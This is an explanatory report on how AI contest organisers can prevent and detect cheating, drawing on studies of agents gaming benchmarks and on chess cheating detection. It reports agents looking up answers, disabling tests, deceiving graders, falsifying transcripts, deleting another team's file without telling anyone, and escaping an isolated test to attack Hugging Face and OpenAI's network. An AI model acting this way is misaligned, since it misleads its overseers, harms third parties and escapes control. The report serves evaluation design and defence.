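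Even a perfect comparison of the models would not rule out human help or discarded attempts, because the registered model could still write the final reply in either case. A limit of 30 seconds per question leaves a person very little time to help, but other programs can answer that fast.

### How much assurance each arrangement gives

Cruz and Aji would report organiser-run entries and endpoint entries as separate tiers of assurance, and reserve their strongest claims for the organiser-run ones. The finer ranking below runs from strongest to weakest and assumes that every contest uses new sealed problems and frozen entries.

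| Rank | Arrangement | What it prevents or reveals | What readers must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organiser runs the entry offline and reviews it | Outside help, swapped models, extra hardware | The organiser and its security |
| 2 | Enclave in an independent data centre | The same, while the chip's protection holds | The chip maker, the data centre and the evaluation program |
| 3 | Enclave on the entrant's premises | The same, unless the entrant breaks the chip | The entrant not to tamper with the machine |
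| 4 | Proof of inference from the entrant's computers | Answers from any model but the registered one | The entrant not to add help that the proof doesn't cover |
| 5 | Organiser's harness and a public endpoint | Hints and discarded attempts by the team | The model's owner not to single out the contest |
| 6 | Private endpoint with identity tests | Some swaps, mainly large or frequent ones | The entrant, about everything behind the endpoint |
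| 7 | Entrant sends back answers | Almost nothing about how it got them | The entrant, about the whole run |

The order of the third and fourth rows is debatable. A proof of inference is much harder to forge than an attestation from a chip in the entrant's hands, but proofs are still too slow for the largest models, and the enclave also keeps the problems away from the entrant's staff. An organiser more worried about swapped models than human help could reasonably reverse the two rows.

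An enclave in an independent data centre offers the strongest assurance when a company will not release its weights. Requiring this of every entrant would be asking a lot, but an organiser could accept endpoints in a qualifying round and require enclaves only for the few finalists. Companies would have to agree to this before the qualifying round. Otherwise, a company could advertise a high qualifying score and then refuse the stricter test without readers learning that it had refused.

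## When the AI system breaks the rules itself

An entrant can follow every rule of a contest and still enter a system that cheats. Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a shortcut earns a high score, training makes the model more likely to use it again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which models searched more and more often for hidden files and grading code, and training then reinforced the habit.

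The risk is greatest with agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent in a programming contest may be able to look up a published solution or alter the tests used to score its code. A model that only reads six olympiad problems and writes six proofs has few such shortcuts.

Hamin and Edelman of NIST, the US standards institute, define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between a task's purpose and its design. Such cases fit that definition whether or not anyone intended them. Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, where the model finds information during the test that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies an automatic scorer without doing the task.

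### How often models cheat

Hamin and Edelman's centre at NIST, CAISI, searched the transcripts of its own past tests, which record everything an agent wrote and did during a run. Language models flagged suspicious transcripts, and people confirmed each successful cheat. In Cybench, a set of "capture-the-flag" challenges, the agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret string, the flag. In 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts, the agent passed by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. On SWE-bench Verified, agents passed by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of transcripts and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, disabled a check instead of fixing the fault that made it fail. The cheating rate reached 4.8% on a private set of tasks about known software flaws, where several models crashed the target without using the flaw in question.

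These figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. They also leave out failed attempts, which CAISI found to be much more common. Every model in its Cybench records tried at least once to guess a flag, and none succeeded.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security firm Dreadnode found far more cheating on the same benchmark. They gave 22 models from seven companies web search tools and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. Each model attempted every challenge three times: once with no rule against cheating, once with a plain request to solve it legitimately, and once with a list of banned actions and a warning that any of them meant automatic failure. This produced 1,518 runs. A language model read each transcript, and a program searched it for commands that suggested cheating. When the two disagreed, the language model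 reviewed the transcript again, and a person settled any remaining disagreements.

With no rule, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Models attempted to cheat, successfully or not, in 33.0% of runs with no rule, 18.6% with the plain request and 8.5% with the strict warning.

Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated some scores as much as fivefold, because GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges but only two of them cleanly. Their own results for the other two conditions suggest that this overstates the problem:

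| Clean passes out of all passes | No rule | Plain request | Strict warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 19 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 7 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 9 | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 |

When asked not to cheat, Opus 4.8 passed as many challenges as before, all of them cleanly. It had apparently been looking up answers that it could have worked out. Each model attempted each challenge only once per condition, and the researchers estimate that chance can change a result by about four challenges out of 23. But clean passes rose by more than that for all three models.

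In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly tracks cheating on ordinary work instead of hacking puzzles. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

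OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margin of error puts Opus 5.5's rate between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

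### Why the estimates differ so widely

The rates differ partly because they have different denominators. CAISI divided successful cheats by all transcripts, whereas Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes only. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are about 15% of all 506 runs without a rule, which is still some 50 times CAISI's figure for Cybench.

Dreadnode also defined cheating more broadly than CAISI did. It marked a pass as cheated even if the agent searched for a walkthrough, found nothing useful and then solved the challenge itself. CAISI counted only passes that resulted from the cheating.

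Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators saw less cheating partly because those evaluators' standard instructions already discouraged it. This can't explain why CAISI saw less, since CAISI admits that it had not told models to avoid looking up Cybench answers. The choice of models probably matters more. CAISI's records included many older and weaker models, and only o3 and GPT-5 found answers online. Dreadnode tested newer models and gave them a search tool.

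The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the task. Kouremetis and colleagues cite METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found cheating in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on a set of research engineering tasks. An organiser therefore has to measure cheating on its own problems, with the tools and instructions that entrants will get, rather than rely on a rate from someone else's test.

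### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very hard hacking tasks. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the site for sharing models and datasets. Agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's research network.

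The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, not to steal an answer key. Many agents had tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

Most of the agents had already obtained a correct flag by cheating. They had read that the scorer would also check how they got it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the effort gained them nothing.

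An organiser that runs entries on its own machines has to treat them as possible attackers, even when it trusts the companies that sent them. The same applies to much smaller tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes what a model did when the institute gave it a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems. This set off a security alert, but the attempt failed.

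Organisers can remove one motive for breaking the rules by first checking that every problem has a solution, and by letting a system report a broken problem instead of persisting with it. They also need someone who watches the alarms and has the authority to stop a run. OpenAI's monitoring software was not running on the ExploitGym tests. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

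Entries also need to be separate from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that cheating spreads by example. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work). If a contest allows an entry to consist of many agents, the organiser can limit the spread of cheating by requiring new agents and an empty shared record for each problem.

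### Countermeasures and their limits

**Clear rules** are the easiest measure, and Dreadnode's results suggest that they prevent most cheating. The rules have to ban exactly what the organiser objects to. CAISI once told models not to look up any additional information about a software flaw, although it considered reading the program's source code reasonable. Its new rule, given in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, allows models to read the source code but not published analyses of the flaw.

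Even under Dreadnode's strict warning, eight models each produced at least one cheated pass. In seven runs, a model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. With the warning, the number of runs with web searches fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which a model probed the test machine for answers rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues suspect that the warning led some models to switch from searching to probing. A rise of five runs is too small to establish that, but the warning didn't stop the probing.

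**Cutting off the network** stops a model from looking up answers online. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline, but lets models in hacking tests install software and visit a few approved sites. Stricter limits can make a test less realistic, because programmers normally consult documentation. Even without network access, a model may find the answer on the machine itself. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file left there by mistake.

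**Keeping the grader out of reach** means storing the scoring program and the correct answers on a separate computer, which receives the entry's work only after the run ends. On SWE-bench Verified, the scorer restores the original tests before grading, so models that edited the tests gained nothing. Organisers can also add hidden tests to catch programs that work only on the visible ones, but a badly designed hidden test will reject correct work.

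This protection is weaker when another language model grades the entries, because the grader has to read whatever the entrant writes. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an experiment in which a "null model", a program that gives the same reply to every question, reached 86.5% on a benchmark with an AI judge. The reply exploited the format of the judge's instructions. Using human graders or several different AI judges would make this trick harder.

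**Transcript review** can catch cheating that the other measures don't prevent. CAISI recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, then having people check the flagged passages and refine the instructions. Its reviewers became more accurate when they received the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. CAISI combines the verdicts of several reviewers because each one sometimes makes mistakes.

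Dreadnode's runs averaged 111 messages and 3.7 million tokens each, too much for people to read in full. Its AI reviewer tended to miss brief signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so the researchers added the program that searches for suspicious commands. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 models under test, so an organiser copying the method should choose a reviewer that no entrant makes.

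Reviewers also cannot rely on the model to reveal its own cheating. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and those that later acknowledged an action often described it as allowed. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models, and a contest organiser may have even less. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The organiser should therefore record the run from outside the machine the agent works on.

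A planted loophole produces clearer evidence. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into a set of programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. A contest organiser could leave a file that seems to contain the answer but holds a distinctive wrong one. An entry that submits that answer has almost certainly used the file. The method doesn't detect shortcuts the organiser didn't plant, and an agent that tests the answer before submitting it may avoid the trap.

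**Rescoring** removes the passes that involved cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues want evaluators to publish this clean score beside the raw one, and a contest should rank entrants by it. The clean score can understate ability, as it did for Opus 4.8, which got credit for eight challenges without being told the rules and 20 after being told them. Entrants have little reason to complain about this if the rules were clear. The clean score can also be too high, because it still includes any passes where reviewers missed the cheating.

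### Who should pay when nobody told the system to cheat

A company whose system cheated can truthfully say that no employee asked it to. If that were a full defence, companies would have little reason to look for cheating. They might even make it worse without meaning to, because a company that tests many versions in rehearsal and enters the one with the best score may be choosing the one that cheats most successfully.

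Under a rule of strict responsibility, entrants answer for whatever their systems do during the contest, much as athletes answer for banned substances found in their bodies. They can't defend themselves by saying the system acted on its own. This is reasonable because entrants have the most control over how their systems behave. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and attributes much of the variation to training. The software around a model also matters. When OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

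Under such a rule, the organiser would publish the banned actions and the review method before entries close. Afterwards, a person would check each suspected violation, and the entrant could reply. For each confirmed violation, the entrant would lose all credit for the problem, plus a fixed deduction. Without the deduction, a system that can't solve a problem loses nothing by cheating on it. If reviewers catch a share d of cheats, the deduction has to exceed (1 − d)/d of the problem's value for cheating to lower such a system's expected score. That threshold is a quarter of the value if reviewers catch 80% of cheats, and the full value if they catch half.

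A company can be strictly responsible for its score without having cheated deliberately, so a ban or a public accusation of fraud should require evidence that people at the company knew about the behaviour or encouraged it. The organiser should also take responsibility for its own mistakes. If the rules were unclear, or an agent came across the answer while reading files it needed for the task, the fairest remedy is to drop that problem for everyone.

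Heavy penalties could also discourage companies from reporting what they find. METR acknowledges that it considered this when writing about OpenAI, since a harsh report might make other developers less willing to invite outside investigators. An organiser could waive the deduction for an entrant that reports a violation and hands over the full transcript before the reviewers find it. The entrant would still lose the points for that problem, so it would never score higher by cheating and confessing than by failing honestly.

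## How chess detects computer help from the moves

Chess organisers have spent two decades on a similar problem, working out from the moves alone whether a player had help. Chess engines are far stronger than any person, and a good one runs on a phone.

In 2006 Veselin Topalov accused Vladimir Kramnik, his opponent in the world championship, of consulting a chess engine during bathroom trips. Nobody had a statistical way to test the charge, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, began to build one. Kramnik was later proven innocent, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Ken Regan ’81*.

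In his blog post *Littlewood's Law* (2013), Regan says the beauty of his method is that nobody has to watch the player. It needs only the moves and the player's Elo rating, a number that rises when the player does better than expected against rated opponents and falls when they do worse.

### From moves to a z-score

The calculation has four steps:

1. An engine gives every legal move in a position a value, measured in pawns.
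2. A model turns those values into probabilities. For a player with a given rating, it estimates how likely each move is.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the engine's favourite move across all the positions. The total is the number of times an honest player with that rating should match the engine.
4. The program compares this with the actual number of matches.

The second step is the difficult one. Regan's slides *Skill Inference and Chess Cheating Detection from Big Data* describe a model with parameters for skill, including two called s and c, which he fitted to the games of players at each rating. In the version that Regan and Guy Haworth published in 2011, the probability of move i is

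pᵢ = p₁^E, where E = e^((dᵢ/s)^c).

Here p₁ is the probability of the best move and dᵢ is how much worse move i is than the best move. The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines p₁. A small s means the player notices small differences in value, and c controls how quickly large mistakes become rare.

In an example position with three moves, the second is 0.1 pawns worse than the best and the third is 0.4 worse. A player with s = 0.1 and c = 0.5 chooses them 65%, 31% and 4% of the time. A weaker player with s = 0.2 and the same c chooses them 57%, 32% and 10% of the time. These probabilities differ only slightly on any one move, so the method needs many moves to tell the players apart.

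If M is the number of matches and pₜ is the probability of a match on turn t, the z-score is

z = (M − Σpₜ) / √(Σpₜ(1 − pₜ)).

Suppose a player makes 200 moves in a tournament, and the model gives each a 50% chance of matching the engine's choice. The expected number of matches is 100, and the standard deviation is about 7.1. If the player matches 130 times, the z-score is 4.24. This calculation treats the moves as independent, which is only roughly true, since one plan can determine several moves in a row.

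Counting exact matches is one of Regan's three tests. Another also counts moves that the engine rates as equal to its top choice, and the third measures how much value the player's moves lose on average. The program combines the three results into one z-score. It can also estimate the rating that would best explain the moves, called an Intrinsic Performance Rating, which can be compared with the player's official rating, according to Oxera's *Computer move?*.

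A full analysis takes a lot of computing, so Regan first screens tournaments with a simpler index. According to his slides *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, the index is scaled like the number of heads in 100 coin flips, so 50 is normal for the player's rating and the standard deviation is 5. A score of 65 is an amber alert and 75 is a red one. The screening is not a formal judgement about anyone.

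The comparison is reliable only if the rating is accurate. A teenager who has improved quickly since their last rated event can look suspicious while playing honestly. FIDE, the international chess federation, allows for this by treating a complaint as unfounded if its only basis is that someone played better than their rating.

### Why a high score is not enough

A z-score of 3 or more comes up by chance about once in 740 honest performances. The probability that a player with such a score cheated also depends on how many players cheat, so the score alone doesn't make guilt almost certain.

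Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 players cheat, and a threshold of z = 3 catches 500 of them. It also flags about 134 of the 99,000 honest players, so roughly one flagged player in five is innocent. Lowering the threshold to z = 2 raises the number of honest players flagged to about 2,250.

The table extends the example on the assumption that the cheats' scores follow a bell curve centred on 3, with the same spread as everyone else's.

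| Threshold | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 841 | 2,250 | 73% |
| 3 | 500 | 134 | 21% |
| 4.25 | 106 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 23 | 0.03 | 0.1% |

A threshold of 5 flags almost no innocent players, but here it misses 98% of the cheats. Better statistics, such as those that combine more games, can improve this trade-off but can't remove it.

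The number of performances checked matters as well as the number of players. About one in 31,574 honest performances reaches z = 4, so anyone who checks 100,000 honest performances should expect about three to reach it. Publishing those three without mentioning the other 99,997 can make chance results look like proof of cheating.

### The thresholds in FIDE's rules

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set three thresholds and approve only Regan's method for calculating the scores:

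| Situation | Threshold | Chance for an honest player |
|---|---|---|
| Online, no other evidence | 4.25 | 1 in almost 100,000 |
| Over the board, no other evidence | 5.00 | 1 in almost 3.5 million |
| Supporting other evidence | 2.50 | About 1 in 160 |

If a player's score is above 4.25 online or 5.00 over the board, FIDE presumes that the player cheated, and the player has to show otherwise in disciplinary proceedings. This is difficult because it is hard for players to prove that they thought of a move themselves.

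The over-the-board threshold is higher because FIDE believes cheating is rarer there. For online games, FIDE puts the odds of guilt at the threshold at about 1,000 to 1, which may be too high. If 1% of players cheat, the odds are that high only if nearly every cheat scores above 4.25. If half of cheats do, the odds are about 500 to 1, and on the assumptions in the first table they are about 100 to 1. Even at 100 to 1, the score is strong evidence of cheating.

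Physical evidence justifies a lower threshold because it raises the odds that a player is cheating before the score is considered. On the same assumptions, when 1% of players cheat, a threshold of 2.5 flags 691 cheats and 615 honest players, so only about 53% of flagged players are cheating. If half of the players caught with a hidden phone are cheating, the odds that one who scores above 2.5 is guilty are about 110 to 1.

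Other evidence can be combined with the z-score only if it is independent of the moves. If an arbiter became suspicious because the player was winning brilliantly, adding that suspicion to the z-score counts the same moves twice.

Regan's slides *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* suggest using the scores in three ways: as a hint to arbiters during play, as support for what somebody saw, and, if high enough, as evidence on their own. The case of the French grandmaster Sébastien Feller is an example of the second use. In *Thirteen Sigma* (2013), Regan writes that his results supported clear physical or observational evidence, and an accomplice later confessed.

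### What the number of closed accounts can show

The largest published figures come from Chess.com, the biggest online chess platform, which uses its own undisclosed methods. Between January and March 2025, it closed about 314,000 accounts for breaking its fair play rules, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. Of these, 34 belonged to titled players, including three grandmasters. In March 2026, it closed 130,000 accounts, 18 of which belonged to titled players, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026). Algorithms make about 90% of closures automatically, according to *Titled Review Process Explained*, while titled players get a separate review.

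In *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month*, Chess.com puts the closures at 0.3% of users. That figure could mean that 0.3% of users cheat and the company catches them all, or that 3% cheat and it catches one in ten. It counts accounts, so a person who returns under a new name may be counted twice, and it includes an unknown number of mistaken closures. It can also rise without an increase in cheating. In its *Fair Play Update* (2025) for August 2025, Chess.com attributed a small increase in closures to better detection of people who cheat soon after joining.

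Confessions are useful for checking whether a detection was right. Chess.com's 2022 report on the grandmaster Hans Niemann, known as the *Hans Report*, mentions four players from the world's top 100 who had confessed to cheating on the site. But people mostly confess after they have been caught, so confessions provide little information about cheats nobody suspects. Players who hope to get their accounts back also have a reason to confess even if they are innocent.

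Chess.com has tried to estimate how much cheating occurs in Titled Tuesday, its weekly prize tournament for titled players. It counted how often players did much better than their ratings predicted and compared that count with the number expected by chance. The excess gives an estimate of cheating without identifying individual cheaters.

*Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* reports that 674 players overperformed at least once in a year, and that Chess.com eventually closed 3.6% of their accounts for cheating in the event, compared with 0.7% of the accounts of the other 3,666 players. Overperformers were thus about five times as likely to lose their accounts. But these percentages amount to about 24 overperformers and 26 others, so a method that looked only for surprisingly good results would have missed roughly half of the cheats that Chess.com caught.

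### The Niemann affair

On 4 September 2022 Niemann, who was 19, beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day and posted a clip of a football manager saying he would be in big trouble if he spoke. Chess.com privately told Niemann that it had closed his account and withdrawn his invitation to a tournament. Niemann then admitted cheating online at 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating over the board.

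In October, Chess.com published a report concluding that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them for prize money (Front Office Sports, *Report Alleges Chess Grandmaster Cheated in Over 100 Games*). A few weeks earlier, Regan had come to a different view after analysing all of Niemann's games from the previous two years, both online and over the board (ChessBase, *Is Hans Niemann cheating?*, 2022). According to TIME, Regan found Niemann's results within the expected range for his rating, but was not exonerating him.

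The two findings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The last of the online games that Chess.com identified was played in August 2020, before nearly all of the games Regan analysed. Chess.com could also see when a player switched to another window during a game, which a record of the moves doesn't show. Its report found no conclusive evidence of cheating over the board.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others that October, claiming at least $100 million for defamation and an unlawful boycott. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled in August. Chess.com let Niemann back onto the site and stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game in St. Louis, and agreed to play him again. The settlement did not resolve what happened in that game. Regan's analysis had not resolved it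 either, because a normal z-score cannot rule out help on one or two moves.

### Kramnik's accusations

Kramnik, whose own experience of being accused had prompted Regan's work, later began accusing other players. From 2023 he published statistics about named players on social media, often inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. He called Titled Tuesday "Cheating Tuesdays". His targets included the grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura, Daniel Naroditsky and David Navara.

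FIDE's fair play commission identified three main measures in his posts: winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. Streaks are easy to misread. A player who wins 90% of games has less than a 1% chance of winning any particular 45 in a row, but should expect about nine streaks of 45 or more over 10,000 games, which a keen online player can complete in a few years. Judging a streak requires knowing how many games the player has played and how strong the opponents were.

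The commission asked Regan and two other experts, David Smerdon and Jeff Sonas, to review the claims, and also drew on work by the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) records their findings. Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal play. Smerdon applied Kramnik's own settings to the 50 top blitz players on Chess.com and found nothing unusual. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games.

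Kramnik objected that the experts had tested the wrong thing, because he looked for "overperforming streaks", not just winning streaks. He also said that he had only asked for investigations and accused nobody. The disciplinary chamber partly accepted the first objection. It said the experts had worked from fragments of his method, because he had not fully disclosed it, and so could not definitively prove it unreliable. That is a weak defence of the method, because Kramnik could have settled the matter by publishing it.

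On 3 July 2026 the chamber found him guilty on eight of eleven charges. It was unanimous on bullying and on failing to act as a role model, and ruled by two to one that he had made reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating. The chairman dissented, arguing that merely publishing statistics is not an accusation. The majority judged the posts by how a reasonable reader would understand them, and held that even a good reason for a private inquiry would not have justified naming people in public.

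The allegations did serious harm. Navara told FIDE he had suffered panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29, and friends said the allegations had long distressed him. The fair play commission mentioned his death without suggesting that Kramnik had caused it, and Kramnik denied any responsibility.

The chamber banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered 12 months of unpaid service to chess. The fair play commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. Kramnik appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He is also suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

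Regan's slides *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* raise the questions of how a model is calibrated and whether anyone can cross-validate it. Outsiders could not answer either question about Kramnik's figures. The chamber also noted that the people who run the established detection systems do not use them to publish data about named players. People who post suspicious-looking graphs of an AI company's scores should meet the same standards by disclosing their method, saying how many results they searched, and taking their concerns to the organiser first.

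### Help on one move and how organisers respond

A cheat who follows an engine throughout a tournament is easy to catch. Cheats can adapt by using it only when a single move is likely to decide the game, and strong players may need only a hint that the position contains a move worth finding.

Suppose the player in the earlier example, a tournament of nine games and 200 moves, takes one engine move per game and would have found half of those moves anyway. The number of moves that match the engine's rises by only 4.5 on average, which adds about 0.6 to the z-score. The player would have to cheat this way in about 60 such tournaments before the expected combined z-score reached 5, even though one good move can win a close game.

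Because the moves reveal so little in such cases, organisers also try to prevent players from getting help. Arbiters scan players for electronics, and FIDE punishes anyone who refuses a search or brings a phone into the playing hall, even if the phone gave them no help. The grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko received a three-year ban over a phone hidden in a toilet at a Spanish team championship in 2024. *FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case* reports that he later lost his title.

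Delaying the broadcast makes it harder for accomplices outside the hall to help a player. After Carlsen's withdrawal, the organisers in St. Louis began showing the moves 15 minutes late, so a helper watching at home would often see a position only after the player had moved. The delay doesn't stop a helper in the hall or a player carrying a device.

Online players may have to share their screens and keep a camera and microphone on. In September 2025 Chess.com introduced monitoring software called Proctor for its prize events. The company's *Fair Play Update* (2026) for December 2025 credits Proctor and Chess.com staff with keeping these events clean. The software probably deters some cheats, but a company that finds less cheating after such a change can't easily tell whether players have stopped cheating or found a method the monitoring misses.

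### Applying the method to AI contests

An organiser who wants to use Regan's method on an AI system first needs to know how well the system should do. In chess, the standard formula predicts this from ratings based on earlier games. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75%, as Regan notes in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*. Adult players' ratings usually change slowly, but a new AI model has no settled rating and may legitimately be far better than the one before it. A jump like the one in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 would look like certain cheating in a chess player.

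The small number of answers limits detection even more. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of solving each of an olympiad's six problems, and it solves all six. Its z-score is (6 − 3)/√(6 × 0.25), or 2.45, so even a perfect result would fall below FIDE's lowest threshold. An honest system of that strength would solve all six about once in 64 tries.

Comparing an entrant's answers with a suspected helper's is also less revealing than comparing a player's moves with an engine's. Engines often choose the same best move, but a mathematical problem may have many correct proofs, and the help could come from a person or any of several rival models.

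AI contests do have one advantage over chess. An organiser with access to a frozen entry can test it on as many new problems as the budget allows, whereas nobody can make a grandmaster play another thousand supervised games in the same form as last week. The entry's results on those problems provide the missing rating. If an entry solved 45 of 50 problems in an unsupervised contest, but only 100 of 200 equally hard ones on supervised computers with the same tools and limits, the difference would have a z-score of about 5. The organiser could not tell from this gap whether the entry had outside help or had seen the contest problems in advance, but would have good reason to demand the logs.

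## Statistical signs of cheating in AI results

AI models have no settled rating to compare a result with, so most tests compare how a model handles the contest's problems with how it handles equally hard problems that it can't have seen. Anomalies include cases where the model scores higher on the contest's problems, assigns a higher probability to their text, or uses information that the question didn't provide.

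Most of these tests check for contamination. They won't detect a mathematician who gave the model a hint during the run, because the hint leaves no trace in the model.

### Matched fresh problems

The simplest test compares a model's scores on two sets of problems of the same kind and difficulty, one that may have leaked and one that is new. A much higher score on the first set suggests that the model had an advantage on those problems.

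GSM1k, which Scale AI built in 2024, is the best-known example. It imitates GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 set of school mathematics problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) explains that people wrote the new problems without help from language models and matched the number of steps in the old ones. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. About 1,200 of the 2,108 drafts passed all the checks.

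The team also checked that the two sets matched. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.1 problems in 15 minutes from the old set and 4.4 from the new set. Two models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

The first version of the paper reported accuracy drops of up to 13%, a figure that Cruz and Aji still cite. In the revised version, the largest drop is 8%. For that version, the team also raised the evaluation harness's limit on answer length, which had cut off some models' replies. The old limit may have caused part of what had looked like contamination.

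The leading models' scores barely dropped on the new problems, but this doesn't prove that the models were uncontaminated. A strong enough model can solve the new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral had protected only that model from contamination. A large drop doesn't prove memorisation either. One model with a large drop showed little sign of having memorised GSM8K, and its developers may have trained it on similar material or picked the version that scored best on the benchmark.

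*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates new versions of old problems automatically. A language model turns each problem into a template with blanks, a program that fills in the blanks, and another that calculates the answer. For example, a question about Alice giving Bob two of her five apples becomes a question about any two people and any suitable numbers. Sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 84.5% on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, but 70.3% on the new versions. Every model did worse, and in some cases a model reused a step from the original solution that no longer applied.

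Rewriting the problems might have made them harder, so the team ran two controls. Scores hardly changed on GSM8K, which is famous but easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely used. Familiarity is therefore the most likely explanation for the AIME drop. The exact size of the drop is less certain because all 16 models answered the same variants, so if the new numbers happened to be awkward, they would have lowered all their scores.

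Newer models show similar drops. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on altered versions, some with changes as small as requiring lowercase file names. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. This comparison had no control like Beyond-AIME, so part of the drop may come from the altered tasks being harder.

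A version of the test that takes less work splits existing problems by date. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found lower scores on proof problems published after the models' training data ended, but could not establish whether the cause was contamination or trouble with unfamiliar problems.

For a single entrant, the number of problems matters a great deal. Suppose a model scores 85% on the old set and 77% on a separate new set of the same size:

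| Problems in each set | z-score of the eight-point drop |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 2.0 |
| 1,200 | 5.0 |

A set as large as GSM1k can establish a drop of this size, but a school competition can't.

### The order test

A published test set lists its questions in a fixed order. If that order was random, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders, but a model trained on the file might if it learned which question follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to test whether a model was trained on the file. The test requires the published file and the probabilities the model assigns to text.

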